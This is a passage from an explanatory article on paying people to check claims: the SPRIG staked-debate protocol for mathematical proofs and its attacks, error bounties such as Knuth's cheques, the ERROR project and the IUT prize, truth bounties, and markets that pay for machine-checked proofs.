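Dave notices that Carol's conclusion needs N! + 1 to have a prime factor. Every whole number above 1 has one, but Carol doesn't mention this fact in her sketch. If the rules of this debate don't allow it to be assumed, Dave can question the step with a $5 bounty. The next level is the last, so any answer must be a formal proof.

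| How the debate ends | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob asks and nobody answers | −$100 | +$100 | | |
| Carol answers and nobody questions her | $0 | −$20 | +$20 | |
| Dave questions Carol, who supplies a formal proof | $0 | −$20 | +$25 | −$5 |
| Dave questions Carol and nobody answers him | −$100 | +$110 | −$40 | +$30 |

The figures exclude the computation fee and apply when only Carol answers Bob. In the last row, Bob collects Alice's $100 and Carol's $10 up stake, while Dave collects Carol's $30 down stake.

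Carol doesn't have to know Alice. A specialist who understands one lemma can earn money by defending it, so Alice doesn't have to handle every question herself. Alice can still lose $100 on a true theorem if nobody fills the gap before time runs out. The debate tests whether people can defend a particular argument by a deadline, so its outcome can be used to settle side markets on whether a question will be answered in time.

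### Why most debates should end early

Formal proofs are long and tedious to write, so a protocol that always needed one would have little advantage over asking for a formal proof at the start. Carré and colleagues expect debates to reach the machine level rarely, if ever. If Dave believes that Carol can produce a formal proof, he expects to lose $5 by questioning her, so he keeps quiet. If Carol knows that she can't produce one, answering Bob risks $40 to gain $20, so she is better off staying out unless she thinks that nobody will question her.

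They compare this to chess, where a master who is losing resigns well before checkmate. They also compare it to a government's promise to rescue banks in a panic. If depositors believe the promise, they do not panic and the government never has to pay.

Such a threat works only if someone could carry it out, so the formal proof of a disputed step must be short enough to write before the deadline. In 2021, such proofs were dauntingly long for most research mathematics. Judging by Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean, AI has made the threat far more credible. The argument also depends on both sides agreeing about who would win at the last level. If they disagree, or if a claimer thinks she can bluff, the debate continues.

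### Finding one bad step in a computation

SPRIG resembles an older method for settling disputes about computations. Reitwiessner's *From Smart Contracts to Courts with not so Smart Judges* (2016) compares the Ethereum blockchain to a court with smart lawyers and a judge who has little computing power. The judge cannot rerun a long computation, so the lawyers must narrow their disagreement before the judge can settle it, as in Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit.

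In the simplest version, a binary search, the two sides agree on how a computation began but disagree on its result. The claimer reveals the state of the computation at the midpoint. If the challenger agrees with that state, the disputed step must be in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left, and the judge reruns that step.

Suppose a computation has eight steps and the claimer made a mistake in step 6. The two sides agree on the state after step 4, which leaves steps 5 to 8. They disagree on the state after step 6, which leaves steps 5 and 6. They agree on the state after step 5, so the disputed step is step 6. Each round halves the candidates, so a search over n steps takes about log2 n rounds, which is three for eight steps and about 30 for a billion.

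SPRIG also narrows a dispute quickly. If every sketch has ten statements and the debate allows nine levels, a complete proof could contain a billion machine-checked pieces, yet a skeptic could reach any one of them with nine questions. But a skeptic is in a much weaker position than someone challenging a computation. A computation has one correct state after each step, so a challenger who has rerun it knows the right answer every time and is certain to win if the claimer is wrong. A skeptic has no correct version to compare with the sketch and has to judge which of its ten statements contains the problem, so even one who is sure that the proof is broken can question the wrong statement and lose the bounty.

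Even in disputes over computations, which the honest side can always win, designers have struggled to make it win quickly, because an attacker with several accounts can open one dispute after another. The Arbitrum rollup's developers designed a new dispute protocol, described in *BoLD* (2024), partly because their original one defended less well against deliberate delay. Cartesi's *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* argues that all three protocols meant to let anyone join a dispute, including BoLD and Cartesi's own, remain vulnerable to attackers with many accounts.

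### A model with one claimer and one skeptic

Carré and colleagues work out how two players would behave in a short debate. The claimer has a private, accurate estimate of the chance that her proof is valid. A proof counts as valid if she could extend it to a formal proof. The skeptic knows only that such estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the average proof has a 50% chance of being valid.

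The claimer may post the proof with a stake S. If she does, the skeptic may question it with a bounty R1. The claimer then learns for certain whether her proof is valid and either concedes or replies with a further stake T. After a reply, the skeptic may stop or demand a formal proof with another bounty, R0. If the proof is accepted, the claimer also gains a benefit, such as reputation, worth B2 if the skeptic asks nothing, B1 after one question and B0 after a formal proof.

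| How it ends | Claimer receives | Skeptic receives |
|---|---|---|
| The skeptic asks nothing | B2 | 0 |
| The claimer concedes when questioned | −S | S |
| The claimer replies and the skeptic stops | B1 + R1 | −R1 |
| The claimer supplies a formal proof | B0 + R0 + R1 | −R0 − R1 |
| The claimer replies but cannot supply a formal proof | −S − T | S + T |

The game has a single equilibrium, in which the claimer posts only if her confidence is at least a threshold π. The equilibrium takes one of three forms, depending on the stakes and bounties. In Type 1 the skeptic always questions the claim, in Type 2 he sometimes does, and in Type 3 he never does. In Type 3 the threshold is zero, so the claimer posts every proof she has.

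Once the skeptic has asked a question, a claimer with a valid proof always replies. A claimer with an invalid proof bluffs with probability p, and the skeptic demands a formal proof with probability q. As in the checking game between claimers and verifiers, each probability leaves the other player indifferent. A bluff earns B1 + R1 if the skeptic stops and loses S + T otherwise, while conceding loses S. The two choices are equally good for the claimer when

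q = (B1 + R1 + S) / (B1 + R1 + S + T)

Compared with stopping, demanding a formal proof costs the skeptic R0 if the claimer's reply is genuine and gains him S + T + R1 if it is a bluff. The claimer bluffs just often enough to make the skeptic indifferent between the two choices, so the odds that a reply is genuine are (S + T + R1) to R0.

In a Type 1 equilibrium, the chance that an accepted claim is valid is

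(1 + π) / [1 + π + (1 − π) × p × (1 − q)]

Of the claims that reach the protocol, a share (1 + π)/2 are valid and (1 − π)/2 are invalid. Valid claims always get through, but an invalid one does so only if the claimer bluffs and the skeptic lets it pass, which happens with probability p × (1 − q).

Carré and colleagues illustrate the model by setting B2 to 10, B1 and B0 to 40, and the two bounties and the lower stake to 5, and then varying the top stake S. When S is 40, the skeptic is indifferent only if there are ten genuine replies for every bluff. He demands a formal proof 94% of the time, so one bluff in 18 succeeds. Accepted claims therefore include 180 valid ones for every invalid one, a reliability of 99.4%. The threshold π does not affect this figure, because a claimer who posts only her most promising proofs gives the skeptic less reason to suspect a reply, so she can bluff more often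 when a proof turns out to be invalid.

### Choosing the top stake

The top stake, S, determines whether the skeptic questions a claim. If he does and the claimer concedes, he gains S. If she replies, he is indifferent about going further, so on average he loses the bounty R1. The condition in the 2021 paper omits the skeptic's gain from exposing a bluff, which makes questioning look less profitable than it is. With that gain included, he never questions the claim when S is below about 8.7 and always does when S is above about 14.

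| Top stake S | Lowest confidence at which the claimer posts | Chance of a question | Accepted claims that are valid | Valid proofs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 7% | 62% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 29% | 100% | 98.8% | 92% |
| 40 | 45% | 100% | 99.4% | 80% |
| 100 | 67% | 100% | 99.8% | 55% |

With a top stake of 5, questions cost the skeptic more than he can expect to win. The protocol then accepts every claim, and half of them are wrong. An observer would learn nothing from a long record of proofs that passed unchallenged.

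With a stake of 10, claims accepted without being questioned are valid only 53% of the time, while those that survive a question are valid 98% of the time. An accepted claim should therefore come with a record of whether it was questioned, since readers otherwise can't tell the two kinds apart.

Raising the stake from 20 to 100 adds only one percentage point of reliability, but claimers then withhold almost half of all valid proofs because they are not confident enough to risk the money. Carré and colleagues recommend a stake just large enough to make the skeptic question every claim. They would still rather reject a valid proof than accept an invalid one, because later work may build on the invalid proof, while a claimer whose valid proof is rejected can improve it and try again.

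They also suggest letting the stake rise over time. The claimer then pays little if someone spots an obvious error on the first day, and the reward grows large enough to attract skeptics when errors take more work to find. Someone who sees an obvious error has no reason to wait for a bigger reward, since another skeptic could ask about it first.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, debates reach the machine level more often than hoped. At a top stake of 40, the skeptic demands a formal proof 94% of the time, even though ten out of eleven replies are genuine. He has to because the lower stake is only 5, so bluffers have little more to lose. Raising the lower stake to 85 cuts the rate of demands to 50%, since a failed bluff then costs the claimer much more. Reliability falls slightly, to 98.1%.

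The skeptic in this model never reads the proof. He knows how often proofs are valid in general, and he asks a question when the stakes make it a good gamble. The cost of checking, which creates the verifier's dilemma, isn't in the model. Carré and colleagues tried a shorter version in which the skeptic could pay to learn more about the proof, but it had several equilibria, which made its predictions hard to use.

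The model also includes only one skeptic. In the full protocol, only the first question to defeat a claim wins the down stake, so skeptics who studied the same proof would compete for one reward, which creates the same crowding problem as in ordinary bounties. A variant of SPRIG divides the stake among the first several unanswered questions, which gives people a reason to keep looking after someone has found one problem.

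The assumption that most favours the claimer is that she learns whether her proof is valid as soon as someone questions it, and can always write the formal version in time if it is. So no valid proof fails once posted, and the valid proofs missing from the table's last column are all ones she did not post. With a real deadline, some valid proofs would also fail because nobody finished the formal version in time.

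### Attacks and defences

A skeptic could question every step of a sketch at once, hoping the claimer's side will run out of time. Carré and colleagues call this attacker the carpet-bomber, and propose raising the price of questions relative to the stake and allowing more time for answers. Suppose Alice's sketch had fifty steps, with her $100 stake and a $20 bounty for each question. The attacker loses $20 on every answered question, so the attack is profitable only if fewer than five are answered. If questions cost $1 each, the attack would be profitable even if only one went unanswered.

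Expensive questions help a dishonest claimer, though. The "evasive prover" fills a sketch with intricate but irrelevant lemmas that she has already formally proved, and hides among them one statement as hard as the original theorem. Skeptics who question the wrong lemmas pay her bounties. A skeptic who knows that one of the fifty steps is fake, but not which one, would have to question all fifty and lose 49 bounties, or $980, to win $100.

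The proposed remedy is to raise the stake, give skeptics more time, and limit the length of sketches and the number of levels. But a stake above $980 would also let the carpet-bomber profit from one unanswered question, because the carpet-bomber and an honest skeptic who questions every step are paid the same way. Shorter sketches help with both problems. With five steps, an honest skeptic who questions them all loses $80 in bounties and wins $100, and the claimer's side has only five answers to write.

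A nitpicker demands more detail at every level until the debate reaches a formal proof. Some hope to find a flaw, but others only want delay, perhaps because they have a competing proof of the same theorem. If there are nine levels, each with two weeks to ask and two to answer, a nitpicker could hold up a correct proof for about 36 weeks. Carré and colleagues suggest higher bounties and deadlines that allow for such delays. They also expect claimers to split their proofs into lemmas of similar difficulty, so that no branch goes too deep. These measures don't deter someone who values the delay more than the bounties.

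A participant can try to plagiarize a defense of a proof without understanding it. Suppose that Alice posts a correct proof and Bob questions statement X. Charlie immediately answers that "the proof of X is X", then waits for Alice to defend her proof and copies what she writes, hoping to collect Bob's bounty. Alice can protect herself by answering Bob, putting the same question to Charlie, and immediately posting the same answer to that question herself. Charlie's claim then cannot succeed before hers. The protocol can use a commit-reveal procedure to stop Charlie from copying an answer in the moments before the blockchain records it.

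The payment rules also let a claimer challenge herself, as in the scheme Lee described for rollups. As soon as a dishonest claimer posts her sketch, she could use a second account to question an easy step that only she can prove quickly. If no skeptic finds the real hole, she answers her own question at the last moment and the claim stands. If a skeptic does find it, she lets her own question expire. Because that question expires first, her second account collects the whole down stake, and the honest skeptic gets back only the bounty. The trick works best when the period for asking questions ends before her own question expires, because she then knows about every challenge before deciding whether to answer. Burning part of the stake would make the trick costly, as it does for rollups.

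### The 2024 version and related projects

In *Smart Proofs via Recursive Information Gathering*, Carré, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) put the protocol into a more general model and prove that it has two properties, "no spamming" and "monotonicity". In their 2021 paper, spamming meant baseless questions from skeptics, which third parties would answer to collect the bounties. Monotonicity generally means that one quantity moves in a single direction as another increases. The 2024 journal version keeps the two-player game as a special case for calculating error rates, and still leaves whoever builds SPRIG to deal with the main attacks.

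Nobody appears to have deployed SPRIG, so these predictions can't yet be compared with how real claimers and skeptics behave. A working version would need a proof checker light enough to run on a blockchain, or a trustworthy way to check proofs elsewhere and report the result. A separate project, FormalWeb3, is building a platform for formal proofs to connect mathematicians with businesses, according to the European Union's research database, CORDIS.

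*Blockchain-based Mechanism Design for Collaborative Mathematical Research* (Lim, Monnot and Piliouras, 2022) describes a design closer to SPRIG's purpose. It rewards mathematicians for sharing partial progress without delay, and expert reviewers for challenging published proofs with formal proofs. A reviewer therefore has to do much more than a skeptic in SPRIG, who only has to name a doubtful step and pay the bounty. Requiring a formal proof would also prevent most of the carpet-bomber's and nitpicker's questions, since neither has one to offer.

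## Bounties for finding errors in published claims

Nobody has run SPRIG with real money, but for decades sponsors have paid for reports of errors under simpler rules. Most of these sponsors skip the staged debate and let one person or a small team decide whether a reported mistake counts.

### Knuth's reward cheques

The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays $2.56, or one "hexadecimal dollar", to the first person who reports an error in some of his books. He funds the rewards and judges the reports himself. Drozd (2019) writes in *I Got a Knuth Check for 0x$3.00* that an error is anything "technically, historically, typographically, or politically incorrect". Drozd found three in *The Art of Computer Programming* and earned $7.68.

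Knuth's reward is too small to pay for the time it takes to find an error. A reader who values her time at $20 an hour would have to find and report a new one in under eight minutes to break even. *My Knuth reward check* (2011) describes a holiday spent looking for an error. The first candidate was a misunderstanding, the second was already on Knuth's list, and the third, on page 574, looked new.

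People search anyway because they want the cheque itself. A recipient writing for TrueTeX, a version of Knuth's typesetting program TeX, had never met anyone who had cashed one of the cheques. Knuth stopped sending real cheques in 2008 because of fraud. He now issues certificates from an imaginary Bank of San Serriffe, whose website lists the recipients' accounts. In *Recent News*, he promised to find a way to send money to anyone who preferred it.

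A reward this small works only for books with many devoted readers, and even they miss errors. In 2026 a reader earned a reward for finding a bug in Algorithm D, Knuth's method for long division, and Knuth updated a theorem that had not changed since 1969.

### Paid reviews at the University of Bern

Scientific papers rarely have such readers. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce an influential economics paper on government debt for a class assignment. He found that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it was meant to include. The psychologist Malte Elson thinks science should not depend on chance discoveries like this one. In February 2024 he and his colleagues launched ERROR, which pays reviewers to check highly cited psychology papers. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* lists the fees.

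| Payment | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, for checking a paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer, bonus that rises with the severity of the errors | Up to a maximum of 2,500 |
| Author, for supplying data and answering questions | 250 |
| Author, if the reviewer finds minor errors or none | A further 250 |

Reviewers earn the fixed fee even if the paper is sound, so checking can pay when errors are rare. ERROR chooses its reviewers and publishes their reports, so a reviewer would find it hard to take the fee without doing the work. At 50 francs an hour, 1,000 francs pays for 20 hours, so whether the fee covers a reviewer's costs depends on how long the paper takes to check.

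The money comes from a University of Bern digitalisation fund, which granted 250,000 francs for four years, or 2,500 francs for each of the 100 papers the ERROR team planned to review. The team decides how serious each error is, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* project page.

Authors have to consent, partly because only they can supply the data and code. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers but had consent for only 17. An extra 500 francs is little compensation for the risk of a public correction. Authors who doubt their own work have the most reason to refuse, so the error rate may be lower among reviewed papers than among all those selected.

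Progress has been slow. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, counted one finished review and 12 under way in mid-2024. A year later, Elson reported four finished reviews in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. At that pace, the team would finish about eleven by January 2028.

Several of the reviews found errors that matter. The most serious was in a 2018 paper that linked police killings of Black people to the racial attitudes of White residents. According to *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, the original analysis did not adjust properly for the size of the Black population. After a better adjustment, the link with racial prejudice was no longer statistically significant, although a link with stereotypes about weapons remained. The report recommended a correction.

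*Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* describes moderate errors in a study of well-being during the pandemic. Eleven of the study's 42 significant results were no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests, but the main conclusions held. Other reports, including *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* and *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, describe only minor errors. The reviewer of the Cikara study also repaired code that had stopped working, and the authors promised to share the repaired version.

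A reader of Gelman's blog asked whether authors could plant mistakes and split the bonus with a friend. Elson replied that the project reviews only influential papers, so an author would have to hide an error and hope that the paper became famous to earn a few thousand francs. The team also bars authors from nominating their own papers or reviewers.

ERROR was meant to show whether paying for checks saves more than it costs. *ERЯOR*, a 2026 talk abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still lists estimating this as a goal.

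### A million dollars for a flaw in the abc proof

In 2012 the Kyoto mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. The proof relies on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), a long theory he developed himself. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued in 2018 that the proof contains a fatal gap, and most specialists outside Mochizuki's circle agree.

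In July 2023 Nobuo Kawakami, founder of the Japanese internet company Dwango, offered $1 million for the first paper to demonstrate "an essential flaw" in the theory. ZEN Mathematics Center's *Introduction of the IUT Challenger Prize* requires the paper to have been accepted by a peer-reviewed journal that has published at least ten papers on arithmetic geometry in the past ten years. Kawakami then judges the paper at his own discretion, using a method he keeps secret.

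The prize appears to be unclaimed, though it is large enough to justify the work. If writing the paper took $50,000 worth of a specialist's time, a 5% chance of winning would cover the cost. But even a critic who is certain that the proof fails can't be sure that a journal will publish the paper or that Kawakami will then agree with it.

Few people are in a position to try. The mathematician Fumiharu Kato estimated that fewer than ten people in the world know the theory well, according to Scientific American. *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* sides with Scholze and Stix, a view its writer reached after visiting Mochizuki several times and attending conferences on the theory. It appeared as an online tutorial, so it doesn't qualify for the prize.

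Kawakami also funds a prize for papers that develop the theory, and IUT experts choose the winner. The first award, of $100,000, went to a paper by Mochizuki and his collaborators. Specialists can therefore earn money by extending the theory, without persuading anyone that it is wrong.

The dispute has outlasted the offer by years. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) still attributes the objections to misunderstandings, and he now also discusses Lean. A complete proof in Lean would settle whether the argument works, with no need to involve Kawakami.

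### A 2007 bounty that an AI agent claimed

In 2007, the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors (a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse) in his online notes. Nobody came forward, and he forgot about the offer. In September 2026, an AI agent acting for someone called Arkadiy emailed him a list of six sign errors. Lisi tells the story in *I Paid the Clanker*, published by the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI).

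The original bounty was too small to make checking worthwhile for human readers. Lisi had about 50 notes in 2007. If a reader needed ten minutes for each and valued her time at $30 an hour, checking them all would cost her $250, more than the bounty would pay even if she were certain to find an error. If an AI agent can do the same job for $5, running it is worthwhile whenever its chance of finding an error exceeds 5%.

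Lisi, who by then had more than 500 notes, asked his followers whether he should disqualify the agent because it was not a person, or because he had introduced all six errors years after the contest. He paid the bounty. A sponsor who leaves a bounty open for years would be wise to specify which version of the work it covers, who may claim it and when it expires.

Lisi believes that people can no longer compete with AI at finding mathematical errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how much cheaper checking has become in empirical research by testing AI models on papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By July 2026, the best model found 99% in papers with a single error. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year. If a verifier's costs fell by the same factor, a bounty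 that used to cover them only when at least 10% of claims were wrong would now cover them when about 0.1% were wrong.

### When judging costs more than the reward

Cheap checking also means more reports, and somebody has to read them. If the sponsor pays R for each new error and spends j on judging each report, and a share s of the reports are both correct and new, then

cost per new error = R + j/s

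If a bounty pays $100 for each new error and judging each report costs $50, each error found costs $200 when half the reports are good. If only one in twenty is good, the cost rises to $1,100, of which $1,000 goes to judging.

Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026) reports that Knuth has put off examining anything sent after 25 November 2026, because AI models let readers produce error reports faster than he can check them. Most of the recent reports he sampled described errors that others had already found. He doesn't want to delegate the checking. If a report took him 15 minutes and his time were worth $50 an hour, judging it would cost $12.50, almost five times the reward.

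Software companies face the same problem. GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

A sponsor could instead ask for a deposit D, which the sender forfeits if the report fails. Sending a report then pays on average only if its chance of success exceeds D/(R + D), where R is the reward. With a $100 reward and a $50 deposit, the threshold is one in three, and each forfeited deposit covers the cost of judging one report. Deposits would be unfair to people who report a real error without knowing that someone else has already reported it, unless the sponsor keeps a current public list of reported errors. Knuth plans to publish an updated list for each book before he considers new reports on it.

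Sponsors who judge reports of errors in their own work also have a conflict of interest. Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, offers bounties on his own papers, including €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he promises either to pay within about two months or to argue why the report is wrong, and to post a note either way. The public note gives him a reason to judge fairly, but he still decides whether to pay.

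### Money behind factual claims

Bounties on everyday factual claims need a judge whom strangers will trust. TruthMarket, a website that opened in 2012, let people put up money against statements they considered bogus. The economist Alex Tabarrok described the rules in *Truth Bounties*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Someone offered a bounty to anyone who could prove the statement true, and others could add to it. Once the total passed a threshold, anyone could submit evidence to a panel of scientifically trained adjudicators. If nobody won in time, the contributors got their money back minus 20%, which went to the person who started the challenge. People could also offer bounties for disproving statements they believed.

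The 20% payment gives that person a reason to set challenges that nobody can meet. Suppose she contributes $1,000 and others add $9,000. If the bounty goes unclaimed, she recovers $800 and collects a further $2,000, for a profit of $1,800. If someone wins it, she loses $1,000. She comes out ahead on average if the chance of a winner is below 64%, so she can profit from attacking a statement she thinks is probably true. Tabarrok's more basic concern was that he could not find any claims the panel had adjudicated.

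In *Truth Bounties*, Arbel and Gilbert (2024) describe a system in which speakers, such as newspapers or politicians, pledge money behind their own statements. Anyone can claim the money by proving to private arbitrators that the statement is false. Readers can see whether a statement carries a bounty, whether anyone has challenged it and whether the challenge succeeded.

The two law professors set up a nonprofit called Pledged to run the scheme, according to the University of Virginia School of Law, where Gilbert teaches. In *Truth Bounties*, Cicero describes a prototype he built as a student at the same school. Neither project appears to have a public record of bounties paid.

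### When a pledge separates true claims from false ones

The case for such pledges is that they cost a truthful speaker little and a liar a lot. Let V be what the speaker gains from the extra trust that a bounty brings. The think tank AEI notes that readers may believe a false statement with a guarantee more readily until someone challenges it, so assume that even a liar keeps this gain. Let B be the bounty, h the chance that a challenger wins it if the statement is false, and e the chance that one wins it by mistake if the statement is true. A liar stays away if hB is more than V, and a truthful speaker takes part if eB is less than V. The bounty therefore separates them when

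V/h < B < V/e

In the first row of the table, V is $5,000, h is 50% and e is 2%. Each of the other rows changes one feature of the situation.

| Situation | Bounty that deters a liar | Most a truthful speaker would pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement, reliable arbitrators | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Vague wording (h = 5%) | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Speaker with more to gain (V = $500,000) | $1 million | $25 million |
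| Arbitration so costly that half as many people challenge (h = 25%, e = 1%) | $20,000 | $500,000 |
| No clear standard of proof (h = 30%, e = 20%) | $16,667 | $25,000 |

A $15,000 bounty works only in the first row of the table. A speaker can easily get around the scheme by misleading readers with vague wording that no arbitrator would call false. To avoid being misled, readers would have to notice that the guarantee covers only the literal words.

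A speaker with a lot to gain can treat a small bounty as an advertising cost. A larger bounty would deter that speaker, but a local newspaper might not be able to afford one, even if its reporting is accurate. Still, someone who lies often would lose many bounties, and the losses would add up even for the rich.

Disputes are also expensive to settle. AEI argues that retired judges would be credible but costly, while many people distrust subject experts. Arbitrators of either kind could also come under pressure. If a hearing costs the challenger $5,000, nobody will pursue a $1,000 bounty.

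The lack of a clear standard of proof is the hardest of these problems to fix with money. If arbitrators cannot tell true statements from false ones, h and e are equal and no bounty can separate the speakers. In *News Accuracy Bonds*, Robin Hanson limits his proposed bonds to claims that someone could prove wrong to an expert and attentive neutral judge. He suggests prediction markets for subtler mistakes.

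Even when the scheme works as intended, the verifier's dilemma prevents it from eliminating every false statement. If checking and arbitration together cost a successful challenger $1,000, challengers break even on a $20,000 bounty when 5% of the guaranteed statements are false. A $100,000 bounty would lower the break-even rate to 1%. A reader can therefore trust a guaranteed statement more when the pledge is large relative to the cost of checking it.

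Arbel and Gilbert mainly answer doubts about their scheme by comparing it with regulation, which faces constitutional and political obstacles and which powerful people could abuse. Under their scheme, speakers volunteer and the arbitrators are private. They also partly answer the worry about false guarantees by noting that readers can see whether anyone has challenged a statement. None of this prevents speakers from wording their statements vaguely. Concerns about the choice of arbitrators could be eased if rival news organisations agreed on a definition of falsehood before any case arose, which would at least make accusations of bias harder to sustain.

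The scheme also needs readers who prefer guaranteed statements. Truth on the Market's *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* accepts that markets might put a price on truth but asks whether anyone wants to buy it. If readers have no such preference, V is close to zero and even honest speakers have no reason to pledge.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

A speaker whose bounty goes unclaimed will want to present that as evidence. How strong the evidence is depends mostly on how many competent people looked. Suppose that a claim has a probability f of being false before anyone checks it, that n people check it independently, and that each has a probability d of finding an existing error and collecting the bounty. By Bayes' rule,

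P(false, given no claimant) = f(1 − d)^n / [f(1 − d)^n + 1 − f]

The table uses f = 20% and d = 50%.

| People who looked | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.02% |

Outsiders rarely know n. If there is a 50% chance that nobody checked the claim and a 50% chance that five people did, the average number of checkers is 2.5, but the chance that the claim is false is still 11%, about the same as if one person had certainly checked it. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that nobody checked.

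The formula also assumes that checkers miss different errors. Ten people who run the same AI model on a proof may all overlook the same gap, so their ten searches may find little more than one would. Larger bounties don't solve this unless they attract people who use other methods.

For an unclaimed bounty to be good evidence that a claim is correct, people who find an error must also expect to be paid. Suppose somebody thinks Mochizuki's proof is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and is sure that experts would have found any flaw. If there is only a 5% chance that a journal and Kawakami would both accept a correct refutation, the unclaimed million lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to just under 49%. The published arguments of Scholze and Stix are far better evidence about whether the proof is sound.

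Knuth said in 2002 that nobody had reported an error in TeX since 1994 or 1995. This suggests that few errors that users could notice remained, because TeX had many expert users and Knuth had a long record of paying. Lisi's unclaimed $100 is much weaker evidence, since there is no sign that anyone searched his notes before the AI agent did.

Even strong evidence may not persuade the people it is meant for. Tabarrok gives the example of the magician James Randi, who began offering a prize for proof of paranormal powers in 1964. The prize eventually reached $1 million. Nobody had won it by 2012, yet Tabarrok saw little sign that this had changed many minds.

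A sponsor can make an unclaimed bounty more informative by publishing who searched, what they checked and how. ERROR does this in its reports, even when the reviewer finds little. In the first report, Russ Poldrack reviewed a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel and found only minor errors. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his data set contained at least one error that the review had missed.

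## Markets and prizes that pay for a machine-checked proof

Kawakami judges refutations of Mochizuki's theory by a method he keeps secret, and Knuth can no longer keep up with his readers' reports. A sponsor who pays only for formal proofs doesn't need a person to judge submissions. She writes a mathematical statement in a language that a computer can check and promises to pay whoever submits a file that proves exactly that statement. Checking the file is quick even if the proof was hard to find. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Nanoda, an independent proof checker for Lean, accepted the whole of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under 28 minutes.

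The same rule can settle a market. A contract on statement C pays $1 once someone submits a formal proof of C, and a contract on "not C" pays $1 once someone submits a formal disproof. The operator can sell the two as a pair for $1, as Hanson's bank did with its rain coupons, and never owes more than it holds. Someone who merely suspects that C is true can still buy at 40 cents and sell at 60. Until a proof or disproof arrives, a trader who holds only one side has to wait or sell.

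### Qeditas, Proofgold and Mathcoin

Qeditas was a planned cryptocurrency whose blockchain would record definitions, theorems and proofs. Its developers intended to give the first coins to existing Bitcoin holders, but it appears never to have launched. Proofgold, which inherited much of the Qeditas code, did run. Anonymous developers announced it in June 2020, and Brown, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2022) describe in *Proofgold* how its bounties worked and how many people collected them.

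Any Proofgold user can attach a bounty to an unproved statement. When someone publishes a proof, the network records that person as the owner of the theorem, and only the owner of the statement or of its negation can spend the bounty. A disproof therefore earns as much as a proof. A commit-reveal procedure stops others from copying a proof and claiming the money first. The network rejects any proof that exceeds 500 kilobytes or takes too many steps to check, so authors must break long arguments into lemmas.

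For the first 5,000 blocks, the software put a bounty of 25 "bars", the network's currency, on a randomly generated statement. The last of these bounties appeared in December 2020, and by May 2022 people had collected 38% of them. Brown and colleagues take the remaining 62% as a sign that the problems were hard. They may have been, but the network was also small and its original software was slow and unstable. Outsiders also can't tell how many people tried to collect an unclaimed bounty.

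Some of the random statements turned out to be easy to prove. One long formula reduced to two facts, that every set is a subset of itself and that everything equals itself. Brown and colleagues wrote a 4-kilobyte proof of it by hand, and their automated tool later found proofs for six other bounties. Paying for proofs of random statements is a poor use of a sponsor's money, since nobody wanted to know whether the statements were true. For the next 10,000 blocks, 25 bars per block went into a fund for statements that users chose in a forum.

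Brown and colleagues hoped bounties could eventually finance very large projects. A sponsor would divide a long proof into parts, put a bounty on each, and raise any bounty that attracted no takers. They suggested Fermat's Last Theorem as a distant goal, and thought the classification of finite simple groups would be an even better test because its proof had taken about 100 authors 50 years. AI companies reached both goals before bounties did. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and the company Axiom has since announced a formal proof of the classification.

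Mathcoin was a proposal for betting rather than bounties. Users would stake tokens on whether a statement was true, and their bets would put information about it on the blockchain before anyone had a full proof. Brown and colleagues knew of no working software for it.

A betting system of this kind has to set an opening price for each new statement, and traders can exploit a careless rule. Suppose a program opens every statement at 50 cents. A trader posts a trivial claim, such as 317 × 291 = 92,247, buys contracts on it, submits the proof and collects $1 for each contract. If the program is Hanson's logarithmic market maker with b = 100, she makes at most $69.31 per statement, or about $69,300 from a thousand statements. The operator can prevent this by making whoever posts a statement pay for its market, so that she would win only her own money. But then someone who posts a real conjecture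 has to pay for information that everybody can use.

A newer scheme, Conjectures.io, avoids the attack by choosing the statements itself. It lists 295 problems in its catalogue, *Open problems* (2026), and pays for Lean proofs. Many of the bounties are $6,720, including those for a famous question of Paul Erdős about arithmetic progressions and an obscure question about "cluster primes". A flat price gives solvers a reason to take the easiest problems first.

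### A market in unfinished proofs

A single prize for a complete proof pays nothing for partial progress. Suppose the prize is for proving C, Alice has proved a lemma L, and Bob can prove that L implies C. Neither can claim the prize alone. If Alice publishes her lemma, Bob can finish the proof and take all the money, so she has a reason to keep it secret. They could agree to split the prize, but Alice would first have to find Bob and then convince him that she has a proof of L without showing it to him.

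The researcher John Wentworth proposed a market in which people like Alice and Bob could cooperate through trading. A trader who can prove a statement redeems contracts on it for $1 each, and has to show the proof to the operator to do so. A later version of the scheme has three rules:

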